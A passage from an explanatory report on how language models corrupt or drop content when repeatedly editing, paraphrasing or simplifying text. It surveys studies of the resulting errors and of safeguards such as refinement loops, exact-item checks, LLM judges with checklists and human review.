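By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs had at least one critical failure. These failures caused drops averaging 19.2 points per run across all runs, or about 50 points per affected run (19.2 ÷ 0.381). Smaller losses totaled only 3 points per run. The 19.2-point and 3-point averages count every drop, even if the score later recovered a little. So a typical document edited by Gemini came back nearly intact, but more than a third lost about half their score at some point. A company that checked only a few documents could easily miss these failures.

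Weaker models mostly deleted content, and stronger ones mostly changed it. To separate the two, the researchers counted the items in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe:

Deletion = 1 − (items returned ÷ items in the original)

Corruption = (items returned ÷ items in the original) − score

The score runs from 0 to 1, and extra items don't raise the count above a full set. If a list of 20 items comes back with 18 and a score of 0.7, then 0.1 of the loss is deletion and 0.2 is corruption. By this measure, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The measure misses a deletion when the model replaces a dropped item with an invented one, so it may understate how much the stronger models delete. In a separate analysis that labelled individual failures, the share of deletions was 28% for Claude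 Opus 4.6.

Someone checking a document by eye can easily notice a missing page but may overlook three wrong amounts in a ledger that has the right number of entries.

### Whether the damage compounds

If a model lost the same share of the remaining content in every round trip, the score after ten round trips would be the first score, as a fraction, raised to the tenth power. Gemini scored 96.8 after one round trip, so it would end at 100 × 0.968¹⁰, or about 72. It actually ended at 80.9. The same calculation for four other models gives a similar picture:

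| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20, at a steady rate | After 20, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 47 | 66.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 38 | 60.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 31 | 49.5 |

The damage accumulates more and more slowly, but it didn't stop. In runs extended to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7.

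New kinds of edits evidently cause most of the damage. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after doing the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when it worked through a variety of edits. The main test runs out of new kinds of edits after five to ten round trips, and Laban and colleagues expect that the losses would have been larger with more variety.

But repetition can't explain all of the slowdown, because it began early. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip and only 3.2% of what remained in the fifth, when nearly all the edits were still new. Averaging over very different documents may be the other reason. Suppose that a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of their remaining content in every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average score is then 96.8 after one round trip and 81 after ten, almost exactly Gemini's result, although the vulnerable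 documents keep losing content at the same rate and end at 25. The real split is unknown and certainly less simple. If something like it is true, a company with vulnerable documents could keep losing content at the same rate even as the average loss slows.

### Repeating the same rewrite

Experiments on paraphrasing, mostly of general text, also suggest that repeating one operation does limited damage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts settled into two alternating versions, with each paraphrase closely resembling the one from two rounds earlier, rather than moving further and further from the original.

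The researchers measured this repetition as 1 minus the average share of characters that differ between a text and the version two rounds earlier, so 1 means an exact repeat. GPT-4o scored 0.81. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate begins with 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". The wording is "dominating the minority" by the seventh round, "overpowering the minority" in the eighth, and "dominating" again in the ninth.

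Switching models or prompts didn't break the cycle, and it also appeared when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text, tasks that are closer to simplification. Most of the loss in similarity to the original came in the first round. Wang and colleagues measured similarity with sentence vectors, which can't reliably detect a reversed deadline, so a text may well end up alternating between two versions that are both wrong.

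A text that is rewritten many times does not always settle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) followed texts through 50 rounds of rephrasing. Some kept drifting when the model chose its words with moderate randomness, while others soon fell into short cycles. Texts repeatedly translated from English to French and back tended to settle early.

Repeated translation can also badly distort a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models from 2023 and 2024 translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a driver is fined after slabs fall off his lorry and write off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car is only damaged, and is worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus is fined $50,000. After 100, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation for an accident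 that includes an explosion.

A company should worry about the first two changes because both sentences still sound reasonable, whereas the explosion would make someone look up the original.

On news texts, the share of facts that the original supported fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, judging by the published rates. Only the comparison between languages is safe to use, because the rates can't be average losses per round over the whole chain. A share that starts at 1 can fall by an average of at most 0.01 per round over 100 rounds, and some of the published rates are several times higher. Adding a second model to a chain through French made the results worse. Mohamed and colleagues found that less randomness and stricter instructions reduced the losses but didn't prevent them.

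### Working from the last version or from the source

In the chains above, each version starts from the one before it, which offices can avoid. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how much this matters when AI agents use short notes to pass on what they have learned. The researchers used simulated worlds in which they knew what a good note should contain. With all six models, a chain of eight agents, each briefed by the previous one's note, got only as far as a single agent had after about four attempts.

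Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. Limits on note length explained only part of it, and changing agents explained none. When the writer could read the full record, a note of the same kind recovered most of what the chain had lost. The agents were passing on experience rather than simplifying text, but the mechanism should be the same when a bank shortens its already simplified terms. The second rewrite cannot restore anything the first dropped unless the model also gets the source.

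Information can also survive such a chain but lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is still available to the next agent and whether it still directs what that agent does. For example, an invented rule, "Refunds over £500 must have a manager's approval", might become "Managers usually look at larger refunds" in a later version. A clerk reading that version would still know that managers check refunds, but would no longer feel obliged to wait for approval.

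### What carries over to simplification

Unlike simplification, DELEGATE-52 uses edits that are meant to be reversible, with instructions precise enough to have one right result. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out vague requests, such as improving the style, because no instruction could undo them exactly. A request to simplify is also vague, and a simplified text may rightly drop things. If a plain version of the refund notice omits an internal policy number, no model could restore it, and the round-trip score would fall even though the omission did the customer no harm.

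The comparison can also miss a real error. Suppose the plain version loses the thirty-day limit. A model asked to turn it back into formal language might well add "within thirty days", because many refund notices include that limit, and the result would then match the original on this point. A company therefore can't check a simplified letter by asking a model to undo the simplification.

Microsoft, where the research took place, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work that people delegate with little checking between steps, not a measure of overall ability, completed tasks or users' satisfaction. It puts the loss among strong models at 19% to 34%. Microsoft also argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools,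 and that the simple tools in the experiment don't represent such systems. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the clarification gives no figures for any of them.

The results after 20 interactions are much too pessimistic for a letter that a company simplifies once. The first round trip is the closest comparison, although it includes two edits and uses documents longer than most letters. In that round trip, Gemini lost 3.2 points on average, and 6.5% of its runs had a critical failure. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points on average, and 13.9% of its runs had a critical failure.

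## Instructions, automatic checks and human review as ways to prevent errors

A company can try to prevent errors by changing the model's instructions or by checking its output. Researchers have tested most of the safeguards below on scientific, medical or general text, and hardly any on business letters.

The simplest safeguard is an instruction to keep certain details unchanged. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested a small open model that rewords AI-written text to sound human. The prompt tells the model to keep every fact, number, name and quotation the same. On 90 passages based on US federal agency texts, the four released versions of the model lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, but they reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 passages in quotation marks. The model's training to reword text may have outweighed the instruction.

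General instructions have worked less well. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to be accurate, the output became less accurate, and the eight-step prompt for the Dutch letters did worse than the plain request for B1.

### Google's refinement loop

Instead of writing the instruction themselves, Guidroz and colleagues had models search for a better one. The simplifier in Google's reading trial got its prompt this way, in a loop with five steps:

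1. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified 123 short texts, averaging 62 words, using the current prompt.
2. Gemini Ultra, a larger model, rated how readable each result was, from 1 to 10.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro split each original into claims, matched each claim to a passage in the simplified text, and listed any claims in the simplified text that had no match in the original. It then labelled the errors it found.
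4. Software added up the weights of the errors, divided the sum by 10, and subtracted the average result from the average readability rating. This was the prompt's score.
5. A Gemini model used the scores and errors to write a new prompt, and the loop started again.

The researchers stopped the loop after 824 rounds, when the scores no longer improved. They chose the final prompt by hand from the best ones and added four examples of short simplifications.

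| Type of error | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Loss: a whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Loss: a claim is less specific | 1 |
| Loss: a nuance or connotation is missing | 2 |
| Gain: an untrue addition | 4 |
| Gain: an off-topic addition | 1 |
| Distortion: a claim is no longer factual | 4 |
| Distortion: a significant loss of fidelity | 3 |
| Distortion: a minor loss of fidelity | 1 |

A missing claim therefore lowers the score by 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 points. A prompt that drops one claim from every text but makes the texts 0.3 points more readable on average scores higher than one that keeps every claim. Every claim also has the same weight, so omitting the exception for personalised items from the refund notice would lower the score by the same amount as omitting an internal policy number.

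Guidroz and colleagues compared the automatic readability ratings with human ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts, and repeatedly revised the rating prompt using the examples it got wrong. Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) say in *Making complex text understandable*, Google's announcement of the system, that the ratings match human judgement better than the Flesch-Kincaid formula does, but they give no figures.

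The check on meaning has much weaker support. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement and report no comparison between the model's error labels and a person's. Since all the models belong to the Gemini family, the checking model may miss the same things as the writing model. Some of the score gained over 824 rounds may also come from errors that the checker can't detect. The final prompt still produced the wrong explanation of "nonresident alien" in the tax guidance.

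The reading trial also doesn't show whether the loop was worth the effort, because it compared simplified texts with the originals, not with texts simplified under an ordinary prompt. A one-line request might have worked as well. Google has nevertheless released the system as a feature called Simplify in its iPhone app, with a warning that errors are possible.

### Choosing among several drafts

A model gives different answers to the same request, so another approach is to ask for several and keep the best. The company behind *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* generated five drafts of each sentence from medical abstracts, with the randomness of the word choice ranging from none to high. A formula then picked one:

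Score = 0.40 × K + 0.25 × L + 0.20 × W + 0.15 × V

K is the share of the source's words that the draft keeps. L is 1 if the draft has between 55% and 85% as many words as the source, and lower otherwise. W is the relative reduction in average word length. V is the share of the draft's words that are on a list of 40 words common in plain medical summaries.

None of the four terms measures meaning. For example, one draft of the application rule "apply no earlier than 4 weeks before leave" might replace "earlier" with "sooner", which is right, and another might replace it with "later", which is wrong. Both drafts are eight words long and keep seven of the original words. If neither new word is on the list, the scores differ only because of word length, and the wrong draft scores higher because "later" is one letter shorter than "sooner". The formula also gives an exact copy of the source a score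 of −0.5, so a sentence that is already plain will usually change.

With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the drafts, the entry ranked first among systems that worked sentence by sentence and third overall. But the ranking used SARI, which can't detect a reversed deadline, and the company gives no score for the same model with a single draft. The result therefore doesn't show that choosing among drafts helped or preserved meaning. Picking the draft that the source best supports would make more sense. Lee and colleagues did this with financial summaries, but they measured the effect on forecasts, not on errors.

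### Comparing fixed items exactly

Some content shouldn't change at all, and ordinary software can check it. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a study of AI errors in contracts, points out that an amount or a date can be compared directly with the source, whereas an obligation with "shall", an exception and a limited scope has several parts that must all survive. A simple check has four steps:

1. List the source's amounts, dates, periods, version numbers and defined terms. For the refund notice, these are 30 days, £200, "delivery" and "personalised items".
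2. Convert the numbers to one form, so that "thirty days" matches "30 days".
3. Look for the same kinds of item in the new version.
4. Have a person look at every item that occurs in only one of the two texts.

Software can find the numbers, but someone has to choose the terms. Here is what happens when the faithful version of the notice changes in different ways:

| Change | Difference between the lists | Error found? |
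| --- | --- | --- |
| The exception disappears | "personalised items" is missing | Yes |
| "of delivery" becomes "of your order" | "delivery" is missing | Yes |
| "We will send the money within five days" is new | 5 days is new | Yes |
| "within thirty days of" becomes "more than thirty days after" | None | No |
| "per order" becomes "per item" | None | No |

The check would also miss the second error if the list contained only numbers, and the third if the software looked only for missing items. It can't detect a changed relation between items that are all still there, so it would have missed the deadline error in the Dutch maternity letter. It also can't detect a dropped "if", a "may" that becomes "will", or two figures that swap places.

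Wang, Zhu and Chen built a checker of this kind for numbers, names and quotations. They validated it against two AI systems' lists of altered items, which no human checked. One of those systems had also written the checker. Between 84% and 100% of the checker's alarms were correct, and it found 93% to 95% of the altered items. Some alarms depended on what counted as a change. For example, the checker counted rewriting "two decades" as "twenty years", but one of the AI systems didn't.

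They then ran it on the output of 11 commercial rewriting tools, using a collection of texts that included business emails. Depending on the tool, 11% to 58% of the documents had at least one changed or missing number or name. These tools are designed to reword heavily, so asking a model for plain language may well cause fewer of these errors.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used a cruder check on a much larger scale. They had 23 models reduce 4,000 scientific abstracts to bullet points and rewrite the abstracts from those points, then counted how many of the original numbers reappeared in exactly the same form. On average, the worst model kept 75% of an abstract's numbers and the best kept 90%. But about a third of the abstracts contained no numbers and automatically scored 100%.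 Without them, the averages would be about 63% and 86%.

Some numbers counted as missing had only changed format, such as 0.37 rewritten as 37%, which is why the second step above is needed. Newer models weren't consistently better at keeping names and technical terms. GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept 70% of capitalised terms, while Qwen2.5, from 2024, kept 87%.

### Giving automatic judges a checklist

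Only a check that considers meaning can find the errors that exact comparison misses. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well language-model judges find such errors. He changed one word or phrase in each of 80 passages, for example "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model reworded everything except the sentence with the change. Four judges then decided whether each passage preserved the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the changed passages.

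| Judge | Only the change | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The middle column applies to simplification, which rewords nearly everything. The judges sometimes identified the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek, for example, approved one that it described as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist, a short addition to the prompt, instructed the judge to check qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes, and to reject any passage that changed the level of certainty or added or dropped a statement.

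That strict rule is also the main reason for caution. Kaliutau didn't include any faithful full rewrites, so the judges may have become better at finding errors or just more likely to reject. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 copies that differed from the original only in a heading. As with entailment models, someone would have to tell the judge which content the reader needs, or it would also reject harmless deletions.

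Omissions are harder for judges to detect than additions or changed facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of judge on checking medical notes against transcripts of the consultations, using pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges gave the faulty note a lower score than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or a changed fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or letting several judges vote didn't make them reliable.

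The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues suggest that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones. For a standard letter, someone at the company could write the list once, which should help because the model would no longer have to pick out the important facts.

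Combining several judges is another option. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up with more systems.

A judge also has to check every statement. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts with a limited number of lookups to verify individual lines. It found 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A random lookup would have picked the faulty line 15% of the time, which implies six or seven lines per draft, so nine lookups were probably enough to check them all. Each figure is based on only 25 faulty drafts.

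### Experts who correct the model's draft

People can also correct a draft instead of only approving or rejecting it. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, simplify summaries of computer-science papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields compared the drafts with the originals and marked difficult sentences and phrases. They found the draft easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then used the originals, the drafts and the readers' marks to complete 47 corrected versions.

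The experts mainly restored technical terms that the model had replaced with more general words. In one summary, the model had changed a "computational lexicon" with "syntactic information" into a "computer-based dictionary" with "grammar information", and the expert put both terms back. The guidelines also told the experts to preserve the strength and scope of claims, but Im and Färber don't count how often the model had changed them.

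The corrected versions were harder to read, with an average reading grade of 13.0 compared with 12.1 for the drafts. Adding glossary explanations to the software-flaw notices also kept more terms but did not make the text easier to read. Automatic measures scored the drafts higher. For example, the BERTScore for similarity to the originals was 0.99 for the drafts and 0.90 for the corrected versions, so a company that relied on it would have kept the uncorrected text.

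Nobody showed the corrected versions to the readers, so the experts may have put back words that readers didn't need or couldn't understand. Experts can also make small changes in meaning. The expert who restored "computational lexicon" changed "detailed" information to "extensive" information, although the model had kept "detailed".

### How often reviewers miss errors

In practice, the last safeguard is usually an employee who reads the text before it goes out. Many finance professionals doubt that this works. In a survey reported in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026), 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed".

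Macabacus' press release *62% of financial services professionals* (2026) refers to a survey of the company's 75,000 users but doesn't give the number who answered. The survey measures what respondents believe, not how many errors occurred, and nobody can count errors that went unnoticed. Respondents also had financial models and presentations in mind, not just rewritten text. Macabacus sells software for creating and checking financial documents, so it benefits when people worry about errors.

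According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% of more than 1,000 US workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. This survey also comes from a vendor, the résumé-writing service Resume Now.

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary-care doctors received AI-written replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before sending them. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty replies on average. Still, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

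If reviewers of business letters missed as many errors, the ten-claim letter from the earlier calculation, which had an 11% chance of containing an error, would still have about a 7% chance after review. Both rates come from other kinds of text, so this is only an illustration.

Human checking can work much better. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One reason may be that speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which readers notice, while a language model's errors are as fluent as the rest of its text.

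Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, tested the effect of fluency by asking 903 office workers to assess a proposal for reducing requests to an IT department. Atlassian planted two flaws in the proposal. It had no plan for getting employees to use the new help page, and it measured success by visits to the page instead of by the number of requests. Workers who reviewed a version polished by AI were 22% less likely to report the first flaw and 15% less likely to report the second than those who reviewed the rough draft. Atlassian doesn't publish the underlying detection rates.

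The reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version, which was only about 12% longer, judging by the reported reading speeds, so they weren't skimming. Polishing here included replacing plain words with business language, so a plain-language version might be easier to review. But it would also look finished, which may be what makes reviewers less wary.

A third group saw the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback, and found the flaws about as often as the reviewers of the rough draft. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the request. Managers and older employees found the flaws about equally often with and without the polish, which may be a reason to give the final check to experienced staff. None of the reviewers had a source text to compare with the proposal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would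 help them notice a condition that differed from the source.
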